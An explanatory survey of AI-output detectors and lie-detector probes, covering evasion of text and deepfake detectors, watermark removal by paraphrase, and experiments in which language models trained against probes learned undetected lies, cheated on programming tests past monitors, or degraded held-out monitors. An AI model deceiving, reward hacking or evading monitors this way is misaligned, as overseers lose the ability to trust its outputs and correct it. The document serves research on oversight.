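A model that learns to avoid the features one detector measures can still be recognisable in other ways. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) tested this with a detector that compares writing style. The detector uses a program trained to tell human authors apart regardless of topic, and measures how close a text's style is to that of 100 samples from the AI model.

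Tuning models against Fast-DetectGPT, an open detector, cut that detector's accuracy index from 0.65 to 0.35. A second detector, which compared writing style with 100 samples from the same models before tuning, only fell from 0.97 to 0.96. It still scored 0.96 when the researchers tuned the models against it directly. The samples gave it an advantage, but they don't explain the result alone, because a control detector that compared meaning using the same samples scored only 0.66.

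Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that the models kept their style because there is no general human style for them to adopt. They also built a tool that rewrites text to imitate a particular person's style, and it evaded every detector they tried when the detector had only one text to judge. Style is therefore harder to disguise than the features older detectors use, but a deceiver who has samples of somebody's writing can disguise it.

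Newer work also suggests that success against free research detectors seems to be a poorer guide to success against the leading commercial ones than it was in 2023. Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a rewriting model against two open detectors and tested it on two held-out ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, those two caught 0.2% and 8.9% of the rewritten text. But when Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, tested the same model on the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram, it did not achieve useful evasion.

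### Current detectors on plain and disguised text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and the same number from each of four AI models. It also tested them on versions of every AI passage rewritten by StealthGPT, a humanising tool. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages and 594 AI ones. For half of the AI passages, Epoch AI gave the model five samples of an author's work and asked it to imitate them.

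In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve each of 642 academic abstracts or write a new one from the article. They then disguised the results with a tool called Undetectable AI.

| Study | Detector | Human text flagged | Undisguised AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | Almost none in long passages |
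| | GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | Mostly around 50% or more |
| | Originality | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | About 5% in long passages, up to 21% in short ones |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| | Originality | 4% | 0% | 18% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 14–19% | 97–98% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 38–44% | 96% |

The ranges for Jabarian and Imas cover different kinds of writing and AI models. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same texts they tested it on, which makes the detectors look better than they would in ordinary use. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality missed between 3% and 37% of AI text, depending on the model that wrote it. The free RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged at least 31% of the human text in every kind of writing, so it is no longer usable.

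Undisguised AI text is easy to catch, even from recent models. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and caught all the text from several frontier models. The higher miss rates in the study of abstracts come mainly from existing abstracts that Gemini had only improved. Pangram missed 3% of the new abstracts that Gemini wrote from the articles.

Results for disguised text are much less consistent. Undetectable AI evaded Pangram and GPTZero almost completely in August 2026, yet it was the least successful of 11 humanising tools in a test from October. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) analysed that test in *Humanized but Still True?*. Seven commercial detectors estimated the probability that each tool's output was human-written, and the average ranged from 0.13 for Undetectable AI to 0.96 for WriteHuman. The two studies used different texts and detectors,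 so a tool's success in one setting does little to predict its success in another.

Humanising tools also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived the rewriting. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, but the range was still 11 to 58% for numbers and names alone. Such errors matter more to a student, who may lose marks for a wrong date, than to someone flooding a shop with fake reviews.

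A student who uses AI only as their university allows may still be accused of breaking the rules, while one who submits a fully AI-written essay and pays for a humanising tool may not be. Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of the abstracts that Gemini had only improved, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. Karr and colleagues regard these abstracts as a stand-in for permitted editing, though their prompt asked for a rewrite, not just corrected grammar. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the university's rules.

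### Retraining on disguised text

Pangram Labs, which makes the detector Pangram, tested whether a detector recovers when its owner trains it on disguised text (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025, *DAMAGE*). The company bought subscriptions to humanising tools and added their output to its training data. It ran human essays as well as AI ones through the tools and kept the human essays labelled "human", so that the detector would learn to ignore the disguise.

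Retraining raised the share of disguised AI essays caught at the standard threshold from 73% to 97%. But it also raised the share of human essays flagged from 0.3% to 3.4%, or about 31 more false accusations per 1,000 human essays. If both versions use a threshold that flags 5% of human essays, the original catches 95.7% of disguised AI essays and the retrained version catches 98.3%. So retraining improved the detector, but much of the apparent recovery came from flagging essays more readily.

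Pangram Labs also tuned a rewriting model on disguised texts that had got past the detector. The detector still caught 93% of this model's output at the standard threshold. That is encouraging, but the attack was weaker than the one Nicks and colleagues used, because the rewriting model learned from a fixed set of past successes and got no scores for its own attempts. The company also had an interest in the result.

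Karr and colleagues found a high miss rate a year later, so such a recovery may not cover every tool. One possible reason is that Masrour and colleagues trained only on the tools that wrote most fluently, and the company had put Undetectable AI in the clumsiest group. Adding the clumsier tools to the training raised the share of human essays flagged to 6%. Both Undetectable AI and the detector have changed since then, so this is only a guess.

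New kinds of detectors may also catch text that evades older ones. Wang and colleagues used Jev, a general-purpose decision model, to classify passages as written by a person or an AI. Its accuracy index on text from an open humanising model was 0.86, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for four established detectors. But at a threshold of 0.5 it misclassified 24% of the human originals as AI-made, so users would need a much stricter threshold.

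### Images and video

Most detectors of fake faces first locate the face in a picture and then classify it. Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, trained detectors that were 94 to 99% accurate on standard collections when nobody was trying to evade them. Adding a little random noise to a fake image made the detector locate the face in the wrong area. Classifiers trained on fakes made by one method failed to detect fakes made by another. An attacker who could tamper with the training data could also plant a hidden trigger that made the classifier accept any image containing it as real.

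Only the last of these attacks requires access to the detector's training. The random noise did not have to be fitted to a particular classifier, and someone who invents a new way of making fakes can defeat a detector they have never heard of. Keeping the classifier secret would therefore have protected it from very few of these attacks.

Fakes that people actually share are also harder to detect than those in standard collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) gathered fakes that circulated in 2024. The accuracy indexes of open-source detectors were about 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images on these fakes than on earlier collections. The comparison can't show whether the makers had tested their fakes against detectors or had just used newer generators.

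### Watermarks

The detectors described so far look for artefacts, which are traces that a generator leaves by accident. A watermark is a pattern that the generator's maker adds on purpose. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, describe a common method for text. Before the model writes each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), a secret key and the preceding words determine a "green list" containing a share γ of the vocabulary. The model then slightly favours words on the list. A checker with the key counts the green words, G, in a text of N words and calculates

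z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N).

Suppose γ is one half and the text has 200 words. A person who doesn't know the list will use about 100 green words. If the text has 130, z is 4.2, and a score at least that high would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts.

An honest writer's style has little effect on a watermark test, whereas a detector that looks for artefacts may mistake formal prose for AI text. In the study of abstracts, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of those in chemistry, although some of the writers may have used AI. But watermarks only appear in text from generators whose makers add them, so text without one may come from a person or from an open model that doesn't use watermarks.

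The maker can publish the method without revealing the key. If it also offers a public checker, as some laws require, deceivers can submit reworded text to learn whether the mark is gone. A checker that reports z reveals more than one that answers yes or no, because it shows whether each small edit helped. With enough answers, somebody might also work out part of the pattern and forge it, making a person's writing look AI-made. Publishing the key would let anyone check texts in private but would also make forgery easy.

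A deceiver may not need access to a checker to evade it. When Masrour and colleagues ran watermarked text through an ordinary paraphrasing model, the share that Google's SynthID checker caught fell from 87.6% to 5.4%. The checker was set to flag 5% of unmarked text, so it did about as well as guessing. A public checker mainly lets the deceiver see whether the paraphrase worked, while giving everyone else a reliable way to recognise watermarked text that nobody has altered. Anthropic has announced that it will watermark its Claude models' output, but Dhingra and Pruthi noted that, as of September 2026, the public had no way to query a checker.

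### Must detection fail as generators improve?

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that detecting artefacts becomes impossible as models improve. Let V be the total variation distance between human and AI text, which is 0 if a generator produces every text exactly as often as people do and 1 if the two never overlap. No detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than V. Adding up the best possible rates over all thresholds gives

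accuracy index ≤ ½ + V − V²/2.

If V is 0.1, any detector, public or secret, has an index of at most 0.595, and one that flags 1% of human texts catches at most 11% of AI texts.

The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't imply that V will shrink. Companies train their models to be helpful assistants, which moves their writing away from ordinary human text. Xu and colleagues found that GPTZero and Pangram classified text from "base" models, which have not had this training, as mostly human, although nobody had tuned those models against a detector. Assistants have become far more capable since 2023, yet detectors still catch nearly all their undisguised text. The theorem matters most for models deliberately trained to write like people.

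In their reply, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) pointed out that small differences add up over longer texts or several texts by the same writer. If scores follow bell curves and each text is independent evidence, averaging over n texts multiplies the separation between human and AI scores by √n. When V is 0.1, the separation for one text is about 0.25 standard deviations. A detector that flags 1% of human writers then catches 2% of AI users from one text, 57% from 100 texts and 89% from 200.

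The results from Nicks and colleagues fit the √n rule almost exactly, although they concluded that extra length made little difference. Doubling the length of the texts raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy index from 0.84 to 0.92 for the original model, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 after tuning. The rule gives 0.92 and 0.68. Longer texts still helped after tuning, but they helped less because the detector started with less separation between human and AI text. By the same rule, the tuned model's texts would have to be about 18 times their original length, or roughly 1,600 words, for the index to reach 0.92.

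Rivera Soto and colleagues tested the idea with several texts at once. Five online comments were enough to recognise a model tuned against a detector. Their own rewriting tool went undetected until about 50 comments were available, although five blog posts were enough to detect it. Universities and online shops often have this many texts from one person.

Pooling works poorly, though, if a student uses AI for only one essay in ten, or if a spammer posts each fake review from a new account. It can also harm an honest person whose natural style resembles AI writing. The detector will make the same mistake on every essay, so adding essays strengthens the false accusation. Comparing new essays with ones that the student wrote under supervision would be fairer.

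### What access to a detector adds

In two studies, paraphrasing text without using a detector's scores made it easier to detect, while tuning a model on those scores made its text harder to detect. Nicks and colleagues found that an ordinary paraphrasing model raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy index from 0.84 to 0.95, while tuning on the detector's scores lowered it to 0.62. In Rivera Soto and colleagues' tests, the same paraphrasing model raised Fast-DetectGPT's index from 0.71 to 0.81, while tuning on that detector's scores cut it from 0.65 to 0.35.

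Other losses in accuracy would have happened even if every detector had been secret. When Epoch AI gave models an author's writing to imitate but no access to a detector, the share of their text that went undetected rose from about 0% to between 10% and 18%. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), researchers tuned models towards human style. A detector that had caught 99% of AI text at a false positive rate of 5% caught less than 20% of the tuned models' text.

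Humanising tools probably combine both. Their makers advertise that the tools beat particular detectors and can easily test them against those detectors. But the makers don't publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the tools' success depends on that testing.

The leading commercial detectors are not fully public, because their owners sell verdicts but keep the model. Reporting only yes or no, instead of a score, would make it modestly harder to train a model to evade them, since two texts with the same verdict can't be ranked. If a detector flags 90% of a model's drafts, 18% of pairs get different verdicts, so collecting the same number of useful pairs takes between five and six times as many queries. At the prices Nicks and colleagues reported, that would raise the cost from $150 to about $830. Teachers would also lose the score that lets them see how doubtful a verdict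 is.

Wide access has also made detection cheap for truth-seekers. Jabarian and Imas estimate that catching one AI-written passage costs between 2 and 6 cents on average. Whether that outweighs the damage depends on how many deceivers adapt. If all of them used a model tuned like the one that cut Originality's catch rate from 89% to 23%, truth-seekers would have to check almost four times as much text to catch as many fakes as before. If one in ten did, the overall catch rate would be 82%, and truth-seekers would need to check only 8% more text. Nobody has measured the share of deceivers who adapt, but humanising tools are likely to raise it because they let people evade detectors without training a model themselves.

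## Does training an AI model against a lie detector make it honest or evasive?

An AI company can train a model against its own lie detector, hoping the model will stop lying. Such experiments have produced some honest models and some that tell lies the detector misses. The outcome depends on how many lies the detector catches, how much the model can practise, and how far training lets it move from an honest starting point. Developers can instead keep a detector out of training and use it to check the finished model, but even then the detector can lose accuracy.

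### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe reads one of these lists. To build one that detects lies, researchers run the model on answers they know to be honest or deceptive, record the activations at one layer, and fit the formula

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights (one for each activation), b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the answer is a lie. Suppose h contained only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the fitted weights were 1 and −0.5, with a constant of −0.5. The sum w·h + b would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so p would be 88%. A real list contains thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

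Several studies cited in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that a model's activations can reveal the truth even when its answer is wrong, which makes probes attractive. But probes learn whatever separated lies from honest answers in their training examples, and that may not separate other lies from honest answers. Detectors built in other ways have the same problem. When Anthropic trained lie detectors on half of its categories of lie, they had an accuracy index of 0.95 on those categories but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

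### Two ways to get a better score

Training makes a model more likely to behave in ways that score well. If lies that the detector catches score badly, the model can improve its score by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses. The detector passes both, so it can't distinguish them. The model can learn to evade the detector without knowing that it exists or intending to fool it.

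Researchers can train models to evade monitors that read their activations or written reasoning, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes one such model as a warning to developers. It is less obvious what happens when developers use a detector to try to make a model honest.

### The DolusChat experiments

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests a way to save on expert labour. Companies train models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Experts who can spot a lie are expensive, and cheaper raters may prefer a convincing lie to the truth. Under this scheme, experts label a small number of answers, and developers use them to train a probe that flags suspicious answers. Experts then judge the remaining answers that the probe flags, and cheaper raters judge the rest.

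Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, used language models to write about 65,000 examples for a data set called DolusChat. Each example contains background facts, a question for an assistant, and two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, the facts include a glitch that made an entertainment app recommend unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the glitch, and the deceptive one says everything has been working normally.

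The probe learned from 5% of the examples. On the rest, its accuracy index was 0.993 for the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest answers, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of honest answers.

The raters were simulated. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the probe missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. The chance of preferring an answer worth A to one worth B was e^A/(e^A + e^B), so the raters chose a missed lie over the truth 73% of the time. They chose a caught lie over the truth 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give this second figure as 5%, but their formula gives 12%, as their later paper says.)

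With these points, lying pays only for a model that can tell which lies will pass. If the probe catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average of

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This is more than the 1 point for honesty only if t is below one third. Every probe in the experiment caught more than a third of the lies, so a model that still lied most of the time had probably learned something about the probe's mistakes.

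The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B lied in 22% of its answers.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Another language model, GPT-4o, classified answers as lies or not, and its labels matched people's 91% of the time. Its errors make small differences between the honest models unreliable, but they are too few to explain the gap between 8% and 93%.

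### What decided the outcome

The two training methods differ in how much they let a model practise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a fixed set of answer pairs, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, so the model never tries out an answer of its own. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, eight in this experiment. A separate reward model, trained to predict the raters' preferences, scores each answer, and training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely.

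GRPO therefore lets the model practise with feedback, even though it never receives the probe's verdict directly. The reward model is trained on the raters' preferences, which depend on which lies the probe caught, so it inherits some of the probe's blind spots. When the probe caught less than about 70% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers, and the probe used in labelling missed nearly all these lies. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic true positive rates. They lied somewhat more as the probe got worse, about as much as they would if they were copying how often the raters preferred lies without learning which lies the probe would miss.

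The true positive rate matters partly because the reward model learns from the lies the probe misses. With 60,000 lies in the data, a probe that catches 60% of them leaves 24,000 examples of successful deception, while one that catches 99% leaves 600. Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model that was given the exact points for each answer, including whether the probe had caught it. With this reward model, GRPO produced honest models only when the probe caught a larger share of the lies.

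The third factor is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one used in tuning models against text detectors. A higher β again makes it stronger. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of answers from models trained with β below 0.05 were lies that the probe missed. As β rose, lying fell towards zero. The penalty made much less difference when the probe caught about 91% of lies, and almost none with DPO.

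The penalty works like the cost of gaming in strategic classification. A lie that gets past the probe earns 1 point more than the truth, so a model gains by learning to tell such lies only if the penalty for changing is less than 1 point. But the starting model has to be honest, or the penalty will preserve its dishonesty. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that companies will keep the penalty high, because training for the latest reasoning models uses lower and lower values of β.

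The probe was still somewhat useful against the models that had learned to evade it. Many of their lies scored below the threshold but well above typical honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have produced more false positives. The task was also fairly easy to monitor, since every lie contradicted something in the conversation. The probe used the original model's activations as that model read the answers, so the trained models could evade it only by changing what they wrote. The results therefore don't show how well a probe would hold up if it read the activations of the model in training.

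### Larger models

The 2025 experiments found no clear effect of size in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models might be easier to keep honest, because probes are more accurate on them, or harder, because they learn the probe's mistakes from fewer examples. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from FAR.AI, trained five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The team, which included both of the original researchers, used a close relative of GRPO and adjusted the penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point.

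Larger models told fewer undetected lies. With a probe that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. When the probe caught at least 80% of lies, the trend was reliable even with the 405-billion-parameter model excluded. The trend was weak when the probe caught fewer.

This conclusion about model size is more optimistic than the 2025 paper's, though 14% is still one answer in seven. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected if it passed a fixed, fairly lenient threshold, so the more sensitive setting used in labelling might have caught some of these lies. The improvement also came partly from the starting models, because the larger ones told fewer lies before reinforcement learning began. Larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies, at least with weaker probes. In most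 of the experiments, the starting model's rate of lying and the reward model's preference for undetected lies had effects of similar size on the final result.

The follow-up also reported better results for a cheaper version of the scheme, which automatically gives every flagged answer a bad score instead of sending it to an expert. In 2025, one model trained this way with a very sensitive probe lied much more than expected, perhaps because the penalties for honest answers revealed information about the probe. In 2026, the cheaper version did about as well as the original, with an undetected-lie rate of 10 to 20% when the probe caught at least 90% of lies.

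The main new problem was false positives when the probe had learned from one kind of data and the developers used it on another. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each probe to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat and measured how many honest answers it flagged:

| Data used to train the probe | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK (answers given under pressure to lie) | 3.7% | 43–67% |
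| Simple true and false statements | 14% | Not tested |

A company that has to send half of its honest answers to experts saves little by using a probe. The 2025 paper advised developers to use a sensitive detector, a training method with little exploration, and a strong penalty. The follow-up adds that the detector's training data should match the model's, and FAR.AI now considers this the most important choice.

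Neither paper tested models that reason at length before answering. In both, every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, whereas real raters often compare two honest answers or two bad ones.

### Using a detector's score as the reward

Other researchers have put the detector's score directly into the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, the false claims a model makes up. When one probe flagged a claim in an answer from Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and training rewarded high scores. Scoring cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for a stronger model to check claims against the web.

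The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points of this came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from retractions and corrections inserted into its answers, which also made the model more careful in the text that followed. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less. The reward probes ranked corrections just as well using the trained model's activations as they did using the original model's.

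Encouragingly, training on the probes' scores did not ruin them. But a hallucination is usually a mistake rather than a lie, and the training didn't reward the model for making things up. The DolusChat raters preferred undetected lies to the truth, which gave models a much stronger incentive to find the probe's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues also scored answers through a frozen copy of the original model and required the answers to be readable and on topic. They accept that further training might make evasion easier than honesty.

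Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used tasks in which cheating did earn reward. In one, a small model answered medical questions and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In another, it could cheat on programming tests. They penalised the model whenever a probe, or a second language model acting as a judge, flagged an answer.

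In the programming task, most models still learned to cheat, even though the monitors had been accurate before training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy, even when they were right only 70% of the time. A model can learn to exploit a monitor's consistent mistakes but not its random ones. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training signal.

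Improving the monitors helped in the other tasks. With changes such as more sensitive thresholds and a more capable judge, both kinds of monitor reduced false agreement with patients to the level of a model trained without the loophole. An improved judge also stopped the model from padding biographies with invented facts, but an improved probe reduced the padding only slightly.

### Reading about a detector

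The models in the experiments above all learned from a lie detector's scores. If a paper describing a detector is published, a company may also include it in the text used to train its next model. None of these experiments tested whether training on such a description helps a model evade the detector.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. A probe's weights apply to one model's activations, so a paper about an old model's probe does not contain the rule that developers will use on a new one. A model that knows the rule would also need some control over its own activations to use it. Guilty people who read about the polygraph face a similar problem, and reading alone did not measurably help them pass.

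The comparison has limits, however. If a judge that reads a model's answers follows written instructions, a model that has read those instructions could apply them to its own draft, much as a student can apply a simple plagiarism rule by hand. A description of the detector might also help a model identify when it is being tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite research showing that language models often recognise when they are being evaluated, and a model that behaves honestly only during tests doesn't need to fool the detector.

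### Keeping a detector out of training

Developers can use a held-out detector to check whether training has produced honesty or evasion, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. Some evidence suggests this can work. In *Honesty Is a Race*, reinforcement learning taught models to bluff until they gave the same verdict on everything. The researchers had fitted a probe before this training and applied it only to the finished models. It could still recover information that the models' answers no longer contained.

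But a detector can lose accuracy even if it wasn't used in training. Wong and colleagues took models that had learned to evade one judge and had three other judges assess the models' answers. The original judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%, and that of the other three by 30 to 34%. If two detectors make similar mistakes, a model that learns to evade one will often evade the other, as with the text detectors Originality and RoBERTa-large.

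Training against one detector can also make detectors that work on different principles less accurate. In *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, Aether Research trained a model on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, with a penalty from either a probe or a language-model judge. Training against a weak judge tended to make the probes less accurate, and training against a probe made the judges less accurate, but training against a strong judge seemed to improve most of the other detectors. In one bad case, a strong judge that wasn't used in training fell from an accuracy index of 0.996 to 0.810, while the weak judges and the probes ended up no better than guessing. The study covers one model and one kind of task, and many of its estimates are very uncertain.

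Its most useful finding for developers is that, after training, a held-out detector often rated cheating as less suspicious than before but still more suspicious than honest work. In those cases, developers could recover most of the detector's value by choosing a new threshold, which requires some fresh answers that they know to be honest or deceptive.

Training can also make a model's lies unlike the examples used to build its detector. *Did you lie* evaluated four detectors on 31 open models instructed to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to lie, the detectors based on activations or word probabilities did much worse. A detector that works well on a model following an instruction to lie may therefore be of little use on one that learned to lie in training.

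### Choosing models by a detector's verdict

Developers who hold a detector out of training still have to decide what to do when a model fails. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that they should discard the model and try another training method. Suppose that 10% of methods produce a model with the goals its developers intended, and that 90% of these good models and 10% of the bad ones pass the test. Out of 100 models, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being good. If the developers instead train a model to pass, and passing is easy to fake, the chance probably stays near 10%.

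The post illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed almost certainly speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to see it looks up the translation.

The post goes too far in calling training against a detector "doomed", since Cundy and Gleave produced honest models that way. Its case for selection also assumes that each new method has an independent chance of working. One commenter objected that either many methods will work or almost none will. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of methods work and that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being good. But developers who keep trying until a model passes will eventually get one even if no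 method works. That model has a 69% chance of being good if 20% of methods work and no chance if none do, or about 35% overall. A pass after many failures is weaker evidence than a first-attempt pass, because the failures suggest that the methods don't work.

The detector loses more of its value if developers use its results to decide what to try next. A team that keeps only the changes that improve the score is training against the detector, though more slowly and by hand. According to the Aether Research study, checking a held-out detector several times during training makes it easier to notice when the detector starts to fail, but each check also gives developers a chance to use the result to guide training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, argues that developers should train on some measures and hold others back, because the measures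 they hold back determine how well they can evaluate the trained model.

Keeping a detector out of training also takes careful engineering. Many researchers want companies to leave models' written reasoning out of training so that it remains a reliable sign of what a model is doing. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic trained against this reasoning several times by mistake. A developer who doesn't notice such a mistake will keep trusting a detector that the model has been trained against.

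## Who should get access to a detector, and to how much of it?

AI developers who keep a detector out of training can still use it themselves, but a company that keeps a deepfake detector to itself leaves newspapers, courts and voters without one. However, giving more people access makes a detector easier to evade, a problem that *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) calls the "detection dilemma". The paper's account was developed in workshops with ten people from the media, technology companies and human rights work, so it rests on expert judgement, not measurements.

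### Who is trying to evade the detector

Leibowicz and colleagues sort deceivers by how well they can avoid detection:

- Novel actors can do original research and invent new methods of evasion.
- Determined actors can test a detector repeatedly and combine other people's methods into a working tool.
- Consumer actors can only use apps that somebody else has made.

Methods spread from the skilled to the unskilled, often through people who mean no harm. In one of the paper's fictional examples, Researcher Roberta publishes an image generator trained to defeat every public detector. Open Ophelia, a student who likes making funny videos, adds it to free editing software. Bully Bob, a teenager who fakes videos of his schoolmates, can then evade detectors without knowing how they work, and a government propaganda team can copy the code too.

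Deceivers also differ in how long they need to avoid detection. Bob needs his video to stay up for only a few hours. A market manipulator may need to fool automated trading programs for only a fraction of a second. Updating the detector the next day would be too late to stop either of them.

### Five levels of exposure

The paper lists five ways to expose a detector, from the most open to the most closed:

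- Public trained model: anyone can download the detector and run it.
- Open queries: anyone can submit as many cases as they like.
- Public untrained model: the owner publishes the design but keeps the weights, the numbers that the detector learned in training. Deceivers need data, computing power and skill to rebuild it.
- Controlled access: approved users can submit cases, often up to a limit.
- Private use: one organisation keeps the detector, and even its existence, to itself.

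If queries are unlimited, a deceiver can beat a detector that catches 99.9% of fakes after testing an average of 1,000 versions of a fake, assuming each version has an independent 0.1% chance of passing. With a limit of 50 queries per account, a deceiver has a 5% chance of success with one account and a 99% chance with 100 accounts. A limit on queries therefore works only if accounts are hard to get. A deceiver who can see the detector's scores may need far fewer tries.

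Keeping a detector private prevents deceivers from practicing against it but doesn't make it accurate. In a 2020 contest that Facebook funded, the best model on videos from real users was right only about 65% of the time, even though nobody had made those videos to evade detection.

Acting on a detector's verdict also gives deceivers information. If a platform removes a fake immediately, the person who made it learns which version failed. A delayed penalty that doesn't identify the offending post reveals less, and publishing only overall statistics reveals almost nothing. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore advise using the best detectors sparingly.

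### The case for journalists and civil society

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups, and the human rights organisation WITNESS held a workshop on access to detectors with about 50 organisations. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) explains that large companies keep their detectors private, while the detectors that anyone can get are the easiest to evade. Journalists, courts and human rights groups are therefore less likely to have effective detectors, even though the public relies on these groups to expose fakes. The gap is widest for marginalised groups, who often lack forensic training and contacts with experts.

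Human rights groups also need to defend real footage, because people accused of abuses can dismiss a genuine video as a deepfake. A detector gives them limited help, because a video that shows no sign of AI may still be a kind of fake the detector wasn't trained on.

Stray and colleagues propose giving different users detectors of different strength, paying for training, and having trusted organisations vet applicants. They also suggest "escalation", in which a local reporter sends a suspicious video to a better-equipped group and gets back a verdict. Escalation lets more reporters have videos checked without giving them, or anyone who has stolen their passwords, direct access to the detector. However, it is slower than an automatic check and requires paying experts.

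Vetting can fail even if every approved user is honest. Suppose 200 newsrooms have access and each has a 1% chance per year of losing a password to a hacker. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 87%. If the detector runs on the owner's servers, she can look for unusual activity and close the affected account, but she can't take back a stolen copy if the newsrooms have their own.

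### The argument for openness

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Computer scientists call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and many of them distrust "security through obscurity", or protection that depends on hiding how a system works. Applied to detectors, the argument for openness has four premises:

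1. Deceivers will learn how the detector works even if its owner doesn't publish it.
2. Outsiders will find faults that the owner has missed, and she can then fix them.
3. People whom a detector accuses should be able to challenge the verdict.
4. A detector that stops working once people understand it was never secure enough to rely on.

A secret can be useful even if it eventually leaks. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that fraud prevention has often depended on keeping methods obscure for a time. A leak to one intelligence service also does less damage than a free public release that every cheating student can download.

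The case for outside scrutiny is stronger, because developers tend to test their own products in favourable conditions. The National Research Council compared the polygraph with medical tests, which seldom work as well in general use as in their first evaluations, because those evaluations use clear-cut cases, fresh materials and expert staff. The Council concluded that even the polygraph studies it considered scientifically acceptable probably overstated accuracy in real investigations. Secret research is harder to check for this kind of error. If governments have classified studies of how trained spies perform on the polygraph, outside scientists cannot judge their quality.

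But outsiders can examine a detector without its owner publishing it, as the US Treasury's inspector general did with the tax agency's AI models. This only works if the examiner is independent and free to publish unfavorable findings.

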